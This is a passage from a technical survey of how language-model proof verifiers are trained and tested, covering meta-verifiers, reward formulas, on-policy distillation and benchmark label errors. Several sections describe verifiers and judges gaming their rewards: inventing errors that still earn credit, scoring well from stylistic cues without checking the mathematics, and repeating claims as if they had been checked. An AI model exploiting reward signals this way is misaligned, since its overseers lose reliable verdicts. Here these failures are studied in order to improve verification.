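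Extra compute does not explain this. Raising the number of ordinary verdicts to 64 did not improve results on the research problems, and OSVerify did better at every token budget tested. Part of the gain may still come from a better search for errors, because the proposing pass covers the solution as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. The results support splitting the work in two, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from easier checking.

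How easy an error is to check also depends on the evidence that comes with it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a valid critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. One solution that Nie and colleagues examined shows how much a counterexample can help. The problem was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and the solution claimed that every cut must then run all the way across. Cutting a square in half horizontally and then cutting only the lower half vertically disproves this, because the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square and no three of the pieces share a corner. A reader can check this in seconds, but the expert annotators had marked the solution as valid.

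An alleged gap is harder to check, because the checker may have to find the missing argument to decide how serious the gap is. That decision can change the score, since DeepSeek's rubric gives 0.5 to a proof with omitted details and 0 to one with a severe gap. The advantage of checking an objection over finding one is therefore probably smallest for some of the objections that matter most.

Experiments with people support the claim more clearly than those with untrained models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions, including 64 from the mathematics part of China's university entrance exam. Participants who answered the mathematics questions directly were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for those who compared two earlier answers and wrote a critique, and 90.6% for those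 who compared two such critiques.

Some improvement is expected because each stage benefits from the work of earlier ones. A majority vote among direct answers, with the same total effort as the final stage, reached 81.8%, and a vote among critiques reached 86.6%. Judging critiques scored 4 percentage points higher than voting on them, a difference of two to three questions out of 64. Judging did not save time on the mathematics questions, which took about 15 minutes at each stage.

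When Wen and colleagues tried the same procedure with language models, critiques of critiques added little. On competition problems that the models often got wrong, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 26.9% for Gemma 2 9B and from 34.6% to 35.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. These are small, older models without special training for the task, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's trained meta-verifier. But it suggests that models may need such training before they benefit from easier checking.

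A model may also accept an objection without checking it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judges that repeated a debater's claim as if they had verified it. Judges from the gpt-oss family tended to take such shortcuts after reading opening statements from both the model defending an answer and its critic, while two Qwen3.5 judges reached nearly all their correct verdicts by working through the question. On programming problems, critics sometimes traced correct code wrongly and based objections on the result. None of these tasks involved proofs, but a false calculation that looks careful could mislead a meta-verifier in the same way.

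### Errors that the critique never mentions

A meta-verifier that examines only the errors named in a critique cannot reveal an error that the critique leaves out. Under DeepSeek's instructions, the meta-verifier does not need to solve the problem or strictly assess the proof, and it does not evaluate anything positive in the critique. If a critique lists no errors, the meta-verifier must accept its analysis as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The critique that missed the omission in the inequality proof therefore gets a rating of 1 in the table.

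The rule probably exists because the meta-verifier would have to search the whole proof to confirm that it contains no errors, and meta-verification is supposed to avoid that harder task.

In training, the score term makes up for some of this. A verifier that finds nothing wrong with a proof worth 0 and gives it a 1 earns no reward, whatever rating its critique gets. This works only because the training data include a score for that proof. When a new proof has no known score, a high rating for a critique that found no errors is no evidence that the proof is correct.

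OSVerify has the same limit, because a solution with no proposed errors always passes. On Hard2Verify, a set of model-written solutions to competition problems, it rejected 84.7% of flawed solutions while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. After Nie and colleagues trained the checking pass with reinforcement learning, the figure was 83.2%. They explain that the untrained checker had already reached the limit set by the proposed errors, so better checking could not raise the figure. On the Putnam problems, where there was more room for improvement, the same training raised it from 70.4% to 89.6%.

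Some other systems also ask the checker to look for omissions. The prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) asks it to consider whether the verifier marked a wrong step as correct. This covers missed errors, but it requires the checker to redo much of the verifier's work. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier compares the critique with expert annotations of the real errors to look for both missed errors and false objections, so it can only check critiques of proofs that experts have already annotated.

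### Who checks the meta-verifier?

DeepSeek trains the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's critiques, to match grades that human experts gave. Its training therefore does not depend on another model, which avoids an endless series of checkers.

The labels only partly solve the problem, because the meta-verifier's reward depends on its rating and not on the reasons it gives. It can reject a critique for an imaginary fault and still earn the full reward if the experts rejected it for a real one. Meta-verification was introduced to correct this same weakness in the verifier. The weakness matters less in the meta-verifier, because the verifier's reward uses the meta-verifier's rating but not its text, and no one relies on that text to repair a proof. But a meta-verifier that reaches the right ratings for bad reasons is more likely to fail on unfamiliar critiques.

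The meta-verifier is likely to receive unfamiliar critiques, because the experts graded the initial verifier's output and further training changes how the verifier writes. A meta-verifier that learned to spot an early model's clumsy inventions might accept a later model's more plausible ones. New expert grades would show whether this happens. In the last two rounds of training, however, Shao and colleagues replaced human annotation of new proofs with automatic labels that rely on meta-verification. They report that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but give no rate of agreement.

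Experts also make mistakes. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they found that 5 of the 42 solutions originally labelled valid were flawed, including the one about rectangles, and a human expert confirmed the changes. The errors that GPT-5 found in proofs with full marks are further evidence, though they don't give an error rate for the graders, because Huang and colleagues looked only at proofs that a model had rejected. A verifier or meta-verifier can therefore lose reward for being right when an expert was wrong, and this will happen more often as models become better at finding subtle errors.

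Wen and colleagues suggest that the regress might be an advantage, because each further level of critique might be easier than the one before. When people judged other people's work, a third level raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 90.6% to 93.8%, or two more questions out of 64. When they judged critiques by Qwen2.5-72B on harder mathematics questions, a third level lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 65.6%. Adding levels is therefore not a reliable substitute for expert labels.

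Experts may get more done in the same time, however, when a model has already named the error, because checking a specific claim is usually far less work than searching a research paper for mistakes. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, with stronger models than in their main tests, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It reported mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed that they were real, although the main conclusions still held after corrections. The experts' confirmation doesn't show how many other mistakes OSVerify missed.

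## Supervising critiques with known errors or reference solutions

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge whether a reported error is real without being told where the proof goes wrong. This is easier for a checker that has a list of the real errors or a correct solution for comparison. Several groups have trained verifiers with this kind of help.

### Matching an expert's list of errors

The verifier built for *AdvancedMathBench*, a test of university-level proofs, was trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. For each proof, an expert recorded and explained the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any earlier recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Its last step contains a fatal error because the proof shows that any shortest curve must be a circle,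 but not that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step contains a recoverable error, an inconsistent sign convention.

During reinforcement learning, a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the expert's annotation and sets the reward:

- 1 if the critique finds the fatal error and every recoverable error before it without adding significant false objections, or if it accepts a proof that has no errors
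- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses some recoverable ones or adds a few minor false objections
- 0.5 if it rejects a flawed proof but misses the fatal error
- 0 if the verdict is wrong

To get credit for finding an error, the critique must point to the right step and give essentially the same reason as the expert. A critique of the circle proof therefore earns 0.5 if it objects only to the sign convention, and 0.75 if it finds the missing existence proof but overlooks the sign. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, this reward gives credit for completeness, at least up to the first fatal error.

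Comparing a critique with an annotation seems to be easy for a model. Ratings from gpt-oss-120b matched experts' ratings in 96.7% of cases, although the model accepted most flawed proofs when it judged them unaided.

*AdvancedMathBench* reports how each part of training the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B affected its verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The last two rows of the table build on the row above them.

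| Training | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the errors | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for finding the right errors raised its true negative rate (TNR) by 4.8 points over rewarding the verdict alone. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five of them and is weak evidence that supervising the critique improves the verdict.

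The repaired proofs made a larger difference. The experts had mostly annotated difficult proofs with errors, and after training on the extra annotations, the verifier rejected 43% of correct proofs. To get more correct examples, the developers had the original generators repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections. They kept about 1,200 repairs that passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5. The share of correct proofs the verifier accepted (TPR) then rose by almost 25 points, while the share of flawed proofs it rejected (TNR) fell by less than 3. But no expert confirmed that the repairs were correct, so if the checking models missed a mistake, the verifier was trained to accept it.

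This verifier also receives a reference solution when it grades proofs for the benchmark. It would not have one for an unsolved problem.

### Matching the objections of other models

The Chinese company MiniMax took its lists of errors from models instead of experts. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes how the company trained its M3 model to write, judge and repair proofs. M3 first learned to write proofs, with external frontier models as judges. Each proof's score was the lowest of several judgements. MiniMax then used the resulting verdicts and error descriptions as targets for training a verifier.

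The verifier analyses the steps of a proof, lists the errors and chooses one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, errors, or fundamentally wrong. Its reward is

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{error}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}},$$

where the first term measures how well the listed errors match the target errors in meaning, and the second whether the verdict matches. A verifier that guesses the verdict and invents the errors can earn at most 0.3. MiniMax avoided a reward for the verdict alone because a model can learn to predict four labels from surface features of a proof without working out what is wrong with it. The company also balanced the four verdicts in the training data, where "no errors" and "errors" had made up about 65% of the examples.

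Both this reward and the one in *AdvancedMathBench* give partial credit for a correct verdict that cites the wrong errors, whereas DeepSeek's can give none. The difference matters in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which compare each reward with a group average. Suppose a verifier writes 16 critiques of a fatally flawed proof. Ten accept the proof, five reject it for an invented error, and one finds the real error.

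| Reward | Accepts the proof | Invents an error | Finds the real error | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvancedMathBench* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| MiniMax | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Shao and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

Under the first two rewards, critiques that invent an error score above average, so training makes them more likely until enough of the other critiques find the real error. DeepSeek's reward scores invented errors below average from the start. But if none of the 16 critiques finds the real error, they all earn 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from the proof. Partial credit would at least train the verifier to reject it.

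### What the targets leave out

A verifier trained on a list of known errors gets no reward for finding an error that isn't on the list. *AdvancedMathBench* requires the model that sets the reward to treat the expert's annotation as the truth and not grade the proof again. If the expert overlooked the only error in a proof, a verifier that finds it gets a reward of 0. Experts do overlook errors, as shown by the flawed solutions labelled valid in Hard2Verify.

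The lists that MiniMax used also omit any error that all the judges missed. They probably contain more false errors too, because of the lowest-score rule. That rule makes sense for training a generator, since a flawed proof gets a high score only if every judge misses the flaw. But when training a verifier, one judge's mistaken objection can become the target, and the verifier then earns up to 0.7 for repeating it. Some of these mistakes will be too random for a verifier to learn, but it can learn a mistake that a judge makes consistently. The risk depends heavily on the judges, since Huang and colleagues found far fewer nonsensical objections from GPT-5 than from a small open model.

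MiniMax wanted the verifier to apply the same standard that the generator had learned to meet. As a result, both models can miss an error that the judges tend to miss. MiniMax reports no comparison of the finished verifier with expert labels, so it is unclear how much less accurate the verifier was than its judges.

Other ways to get known errors take less work. If a solution is valid, any fatal error that a model claims to find in it must be false, so no one has to examine the claim. Nie and colleagues used this to train the pass of OSVerify that checks proposed errors. Their training set had 903 false errors, all from valid solutions, and 784 real ones from flawed solutions. For the real ones, they used reference answers and any available grading guidelines to propose and screen errors, and kept those judged substantial in at least three of five votes. The weakness is that if a flawed solution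 is mislabeled as valid, a real error found in it becomes an example of a false one.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 prose proofs without human annotation. In one proof, the fifth step asserts without justification that conjugation by *y* leaves *x* unchanged, so the first four steps are labelled correct and the last two incorrect. The trained verifier reads ordinary prose and doesn't need Lean. With the same training method and budget, it beat verifiers trained on existing human-labelled data on four of five benchmarks.

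These labels show where a proof first fails but not why, so they can't be used to check whether a critique gives the right reason. A proof can also fail in Lean because it was translated badly into code. *LeanPRM* keeps only proofs whose first failure was a mathematical error, so the accuracy of its labels depends on how well it sorts the two kinds of failure.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

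GenRM's developers found that a model writes better critiques when it can see a reference solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the same effect without needing a list of errors. One model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher reads the problem, the attempted solution and the reference solution, while the student reads only the problem and the attempt. Training brings the student's critiques closer to those the teacher would write, and only the student is used afterwards.

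The method for this is called on-policy distillation, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution *y* to a problem *x*.
2. The student reads both and writes a critique and verdict *z*, one token at a time.
3. At each position in that text, the student and the teacher each give a probability to every possible next token. The teacher reads the same text so far, but also has the reference solution *y*\*.
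4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Written out token by token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,z_{<t}),\; V^\star(\cdot\mid x,y,y^\star,z_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $V_\theta$ is the student, $V^\star$ is the teacher and $z_{<t}$ is the text before token *t*. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions *P* and *Q* are. It compares each of them with their average, *M*:

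$$D(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

Suppose the student has generated "The count in the second case is". For the next word, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "right" and 0.1 to "wrong". The teacher's input includes the reference solution, which has a different count, and it assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.28. If the teacher had assigned 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence would have been about 0.003. Training therefore pushes the student to change mostly at the words where the reference solution affects the teacher's prediction.

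This gives the student something to learn from even when it never finds the error on its own. A reward for the whole critique can't do that, because if every critique in a group misses the error, they all get the same reward.

Wu and Raghunathan add a second loss term that uses reinforcement learning to reward the student when its verdict is right. They check the verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the known one. The method therefore needs problems with final answers as well as reference solutions, and it would reward the student for accepting the hexagon solution, whose two errors cancel out.

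### Why copying the teacher failed

A simpler approach is to have the teacher write critiques and fine-tune the student on them. Wu and Raghunathan tried this and saw no improvement, though they do not claim that imitation fails in general. They explain that the student practises only continuing the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own, and after a few words that the teacher would not have written, it is in a situation that training never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text during training too.

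Imitation may also teach the student to state results without working them out. The teacher can write that a count should be 48 because the reference solution contains that number, but the student learns to produce the same sentence without seeing that solution. On-policy distillation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the teacher can still assign a higher probability to a token that only the reference solution justifies.

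Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a similar failure with different data in *ProofVerifier*. They fine-tuned a model on the reasoning that larger models had written while judging proofs, and its own reasoning got worse. They suspect that it copied quirks of style. Imitation worked for GenRM, but its small Gemma models had much less reasoning ability to lose than the models in these two experiments, which had already learned to reason at length.

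### Results in a refinement loop

Wu and Raghunathan tested their verifier in a refinement loop. If the verifier rejects a solution, the generator uses the critique to revise it, until the verifier accepts or 20 rounds have passed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, served as both generator and verifier on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. On the "hardest" set, Qwen3-8B had failed all 32 of its attempts at each problem, and on the "hard" set it had succeeded in less than a fifth of them.

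With the trained verifier, 5.5% of Qwen3-8B's final solutions were correct on the hardest problems and 27.4% on the hard ones. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 2.7% and 17.8% without a verifier, but it had only one attempt at each problem, while Qwen3-8B could revise its solution up to 20 times. With an untrained verifier, Qwen3-8B scored 20.6% on the hard problems, so training the verifier accounts for 6.8 points of the 9.6-point lead over Qwen3-32B there.

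Training mattered more than model size. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4% on the hard problems, almost as good as the 8-billion one, and one with 1.7 billion reached 21.7%.

The gains were much larger in science. On the hardest questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark, the share of correct solutions rose from 1.5% without a verifier to 21.0% with the trained one, but was only 2.1% with an untrained verifier. Some of this gain may come from the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, where a generator can reach the right answer by elimination if the verifier keeps rejecting its wrong choices.

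A better verifier can help by giving more accurate verdicts or more useful critiques. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the text given to the generator. The baseline was a fixed sentence telling the generator that its solution appeared to be incorrect. On the hard problems, critiques from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points to this baseline, and critiques from the trained one added another 3.2. Training therefore made the critiques more useful, although the untrained verifier already provided most of the benefit.

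A more useful critique can still be false. Wu and Raghunathan print a problem about a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day. At the time in question, the watch has advanced 140 hours, but slightly more real time has passed because it runs slow. The solution gets the wrong answer by treating the 140 hours as real time. The trained verifier correctly rejects it, but its critique calls 140 hours incorrect and then calculates the correct figure as 140 hours. The critique then says that the correction should use the actual elapsed time, which is close to the real error, and that the time should be in days instead of hours, which is irrelevant. The untrained verifier does worse, rejecting the solution even though its critique concludes that the answer is correct.

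Other critiques by the trained verifier are better. In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The solution assumes that the sequence approaches the plain average of the first 2,020 terms. The trained verifier identifies this as the mistake, while the untrained verifier had accepted the solution. These examples were chosen to show what training improved, so they don't show how often the trained verifier's critiques are sound.

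### The comparison with a meta-verifier

Wu and Raghunathan also trained a verifier with a reward from a meta-verifier and report that this had little effect on the refinement loop. A reward for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

This result is limited evidence about DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was not available, so the experiment used GPT-5.2, which had not been trained on expert grades of critiques. The experiment also measured whether the generator reached the right final answer, whereas DeepSeek introduced meta-verification to stop the verifier from inventing errors. A verifier can invent fewer errors without the generator solving more problems. For example, a small generator may be unable to repair an error even when a critique describes it correctly.

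The difficulty of the problems could also explain the result. If Qwen3-8B rarely finds the real error in their solutions, most of its critiques will get the same low rating and it will learn little from the reward. DeepSeek started from a much stronger model. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of verifier from a strong model and have experts grade their critiques.

There are also doubts about distillation from a teacher with extra information. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two methods that train generators this way. In one, showing the teacher the reference solution barely changed its probabilities. Most of the improvement came from switching on extended thinking mode for the teacher but not the student. The other method had been reported to improve results on programming problems that were also used for training. When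 they tested Qwen3-8B on new problems, this method lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7.

Neither finding carries over directly to verifiers. A reference solution probably matters more for judging, because comparing its final answer with the one being judged is often enough to settle the verdict. Wu and Raghunathan also removed test problems that closely resembled the training problems. A teacher that can compare answers doesn't have to locate the error, though, and some of the student's critiques look as if they came from such a teacher. In one, the student states that the final answer is wrong and the counting "incomplete", without naming a false step. Training a second student with a teacher that sees an unrelated solution would show how much the reference contributes.

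### Labels without an expert for every proof

Yang and colleagues focused on getting many reliable labels for the verdict and did not supervise the critique's mathematics. They started with competition problems that have known solutions. Language models wrote new proofs, rephrased correct ones, or filled in steps hidden from a correct proof, which tends to produce subtle errors.

Three models then judged each proof, one of them three times, and Yang and colleagues kept the proof only if all five judgements agreed. They divided the data into slices, each containing the proofs that one model had written in one way for one source of problems. People checked samples from each slice in three rounds, which required 75%, 80% and then 90% agreement between people and models. If a slice failed a round, Yang and colleagues discarded all of it. Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%.

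This produced 20,904 labelled proofs, including several thousand written by humans, with less than 100 hours of human checking. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. If the 94.3% holds throughout, around 860 of the 15,076 proofs that models both wrote and labelled are mislabelled. Requiring agreement also removes the proofs that are hardest for the models to judge, and it can't catch an error that all three models miss.

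In training, the verifier receives a reward when its verdict matches the label, unless another model finds that the critique is repetitive or incoherent, or that it ends in an abrupt verdict. Yang and colleagues added this check because training often collapsed soon after such text appeared. The check does not cover the mathematics, so a fluent critique that invents an error can still receive the full reward if its verdict matches the label.

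This training raised accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8-billion-parameter verifier and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier still accepted about 40% of the flawed proofs.

| Method | Data needed | What training rewards or imitates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned meta-verifier (Shao and colleagues) | Expert scores for proofs and expert grades for critiques | The right score, multiplied by a rating of the critique | The meta-verifier can misjudge an error, and ignores errors that the critique omits |
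| Matching expert annotations (*AdvancedMathBench*) | About 2,000 annotated proofs and 1,200 repaired ones | The right verdict, with more for the expert's errors | No credit for real errors that the expert missed |
| Matching model judges (MiniMax) | Stored judgements from frontier models | 0.7 for the judges' errors and 0.3 for their verdict | The verifier can learn the judges' mistakes |
| Checking proposed errors (Nie and colleagues) | Solutions labelled valid or flawed, with reference answers | The right decision on whether an error is real and serious | A wrong "valid" label makes a real error count as false |
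| Step labels from Lean (*LeanPRM*) | Prose proofs that Lean can help to label | The right label for each step | Labels give no reason for an error |
| Self-trained verification (Wu and Raghunathan) | Reference solutions and final answers | The teacher's token probabilities, plus the right verdict | The teacher can reject a solution without locating its error |
| Audited verdict labels (Yang and colleagues) | Unanimous model judgements and human spot checks | The right verdict, if the critique is fluent | Invented errors can earn the full reward |

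## Testing a verifier before trusting it

A verifier's test score measures how often it agrees with a set of labels on a set of proofs. The score can be misleading if some labels are wrong, or if the correct proofs differ from the flawed ones in something other than their mathematics. A sound test therefore needs reliable labels and both correct and flawed proofs from each generator. It should also report separately how often the verifier accepts correct proofs (TPR) and rejects flawed ones (TNR), and check the critique as well as the verdict. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) examined several test sets in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* and found that a program can score well on one of them without understanding any proofs.

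### Wrong labels

The Open Proof Corpus (OPC) contains model-written proofs that people have marked correct or incorrect, with about 3,000 for training and 292 for testing. The markers are right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so a perfect verifier would agree with only about 90.4% of the labels. When Mahdavi and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, it agreed with 87.67% of the labels. That is 2.7 points, or about eight proofs, below a perfect verifier's expected score.

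The model's true accuracy is hard to recover from its score. Let *a* be the probability that the verifier is right and *h* the probability that the label is right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

If the markers are right 90.4% of the time (*h* = 0.904) and their mistakes are independent of the verifier's, 87.67% agreement implies that the verifier's accuracy, *a*, is about 97%. But a subtle gap in a solution can fool both a marker and the verifier, and the test then counts the verifier's mistake as a success. If the verifier repeated every one of the markers' mistakes, its true accuracy would be 78%.

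Wrong labels can also be concentrated in one class. In a blind audit of the labels that *LeanPRM* derived from Lean, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found nothing wrong with 13 of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors. *LeanPRM* says most of those 13 had failed in Lean for formal reasons. Labels like these would distort a verifier's TNR much more than its TPR. The opposite happened in a related task, checking whether a formal statement matches the original prose. A numerical check described in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) flagged 41 statements labelled "correct" in one dataset, and all 41 had real defects.

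A test designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) to make 48 versions, each with errors meant to lower the score by a certain number of points on a scale from 0 to 7. Two experts still gave the same score only 58% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large differences most. All 14 models tested stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

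The result with a reference is striking because the flawed solutions were altered copies of correct ones, so a model could look for the differences. But a good score on planted errors wouldn't show that a verifier can catch the errors a generator makes on its own.

### Scoring well without checking the mathematics

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on OPC using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text. It scored 75.34% on the test proofs, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from 2025. They also tried a rule that needs no training:

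1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", reject the proof.
2. Otherwise, accept the proof if it contains "---", and reject it if it doesn't.

This rule scored 65.07%, better than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. It works because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate the parts of a proof with "---".

A verifier trained on OPC could learn these cues, and using them would raise its score on a test with the same imbalance. A general-purpose model hasn't seen the labels, so it may not use the same cues when it judges these proofs.

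To remove these cues, Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from 19 hard competition problems with final answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. A rule based only on the topic or the generator does no better than chance on this set.

The same kind of imbalance affects the Putnam test that Nie and colleagues used for OSVerify. The valid proofs are official solutions and the flawed ones come from models, so a verifier could tell many of them apart by style. The pass that checks proposed errors was trained partly on other Putnam proofs from the same collection, and this training raised the share of flawed Putnam proofs rejected by 19 points. On research problems, the share rose by only 4 points, from 58.0% to 62.3%. Style may explain some of the difference, although the research problems are also harder.

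### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy counts false acceptances and false rejections together, so it can hide a large change in one of them. In one experiment, Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge 429 competition proofs in two ways: as a whole, and by dividing each proof into steps and accepting it only if every step passed. Accuracy was 89.1% with the first method and 85.1% with the second, but the TPR, the share of correct proofs accepted, fell from 78.5% to 36.4%. Accuracy changed little because the published figures imply that only about 22% of the proofs were correct, so rejecting every proof would have given an accuracy of about 78%.

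GPT-5 judged 48 attempts by gpt-oss-120b at two hard USAMO problems and was right about 41 of them, or 85%. This accuracy overstates how well it did, because all 48 attempts were flawed and so all seven that it accepted were wrong. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix the problem.

One of the proofs that GPT-5 accepted was meant to show that, for even *k*, *n* + 1 divides the sum of the *k*th powers of the binomial coefficients $\binom{n}{0},\dots,\binom{n}{n}$. The proof expresses this sum as the number of certain tables with *n* rows. It places the rows on *n* corners of a polygon with *n* + 1 corners and puts a marker on the remaining corner. Rotating the polygon gives *n* + 1 different arrangements, so the number of arrangements is a multiple of *n* + 1. The proof wrongly claims that there are as many tables as arrangements, when each table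 appears in *n* + 1 arrangements. For *n* = 2 and *k* = 2, there are 6 tables and 18 arrangements. GPT-5 called the counting clear and noted that the conclusion was the expected one.

Nie and colleagues measure a verifier by the average number of solutions experts must read for each valid one they receive. This number is 1 divided by the probability that an accepted solution is correct. Suppose 5% of solutions are valid and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Ordinary repeated verdicts reached a TNR of 35.9% on the research problems, at which experts would read 13.8 solutions for each valid one. At OSVerify's TNR of 58.0%, they would read 9.4. These figures are slightly optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the result.

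### What reinforcement learning improved

Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-30B on OPC, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. They tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 olympiads and on the balanced final-answer problems, taking the majority of five verdicts as its judgment. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the same as the TPR.

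| Verifier | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, untrained | 22.88% | 99.96% | 60.41% | 67.43% |
| Standard prompt, trained | 54.03% | 94.57% | 62.59% | 17.18% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 57.58% | 87.06% | 64.85% | 15.53% |

Training more than doubled precision on proofs and lowered recall by only five points. On the final-answer problems, recall fell sharply and precision rose by about two points, which is within the variation between runs.

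Half of the final-answer solutions have the right answer, so these figures can also be used to calculate the share of wrong ones the verifier accepted, which is *t*(1 − *P*)/*P* for precision *P* and recall *t*. Before training, the verifier accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong ones. After training, it accepted 17% and 10%. Training made it about four times less likely to accept either kind, but no better at telling them apart.

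Mahdavi and colleagues think training mainly made the verifier stricter and better at noticing faults of style, such as missing justifications, without improving its judgement of the mathematics. The last row of the table supports this. The strict prompt, an instruction to accept a solution only if it rigorously justifies every step, produced almost the same results without training. The large gain on proofs may also be partly due to style, because Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs in that test.

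The labels for these problems depend only on the final answer, so some of the solutions counted against the trained verifier's recall probably reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and it was right to reject them. The low precision is stronger evidence against the verifier, since 37% of the solutions it accepted had the wrong answer.

The result also comes from a single medium-sized model trained on about 3,000 proofs with noisy labels. Mahdavi and colleagues expect that improving its mathematical judgement would require harder proofs and longer training, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't improve it.

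### Prompts, rubrics and several judges

The strict prompt affected models very differently. Qwen3-30B still accepted 87% of the correct olympiad proofs, while gpt-oss-120b accepted only 45%. However, 94% of the proofs gpt-oss-120b accepted were correct, up from 46% under the standard prompt. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. Training reduced this sensitivity to the prompt, and Qwen3-30B ended up with similar precision and recall whichever of the two prompts it was trained with.

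Giving the verifier a rubric, or marking scheme, for the problem had mixed effects. On the olympiad proofs, it raised the untrained Qwen3-30B's precision by less than two points. On the 429 competition proofs, it raised precision from 39.2% to 60.8% but lowered recall from 91.1% to 84.7%. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that rubrics give no significant gain overall, but the result on the competition proofs is a large improvement for a weaker model. On the final-answer problems, precision rose to 92%, but the rubric there was just the expected answer, so the verifier only had to compare two answers.

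Ospanov and colleagues found that giving models a reference solution and marking scheme raised their agreement with the experts by 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with this material because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different models to choose the best of eight proofs for each of 60 problems, the average usually did no better than the strongest judge alone. The exception was an average that included a small model trained on OPC. The test problems also came from OPC, so that model may have helped because it was familiar with this kind of data. Adding judges probably helped little because they share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a finding that nine frontier judges were worth only about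 two independent votes.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests verifiers, checks whether a verifier rejected a proof for the right reason, which none of the figures above show. It has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each with an expert's analysis. The expert looks past minor slips and identifies the first fatal error, because the earliest mistake in a proof often doesn't invalidate it.

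The benchmark gives two sets of scores, one based only on the verdict. For the other, gpt-oss-120b compares the critique with the expert's analysis and scores it 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, the same scale used as the reward in training the project's own verifier.

| Model | TPR, verdict only | TNR, verdict only | TNR, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
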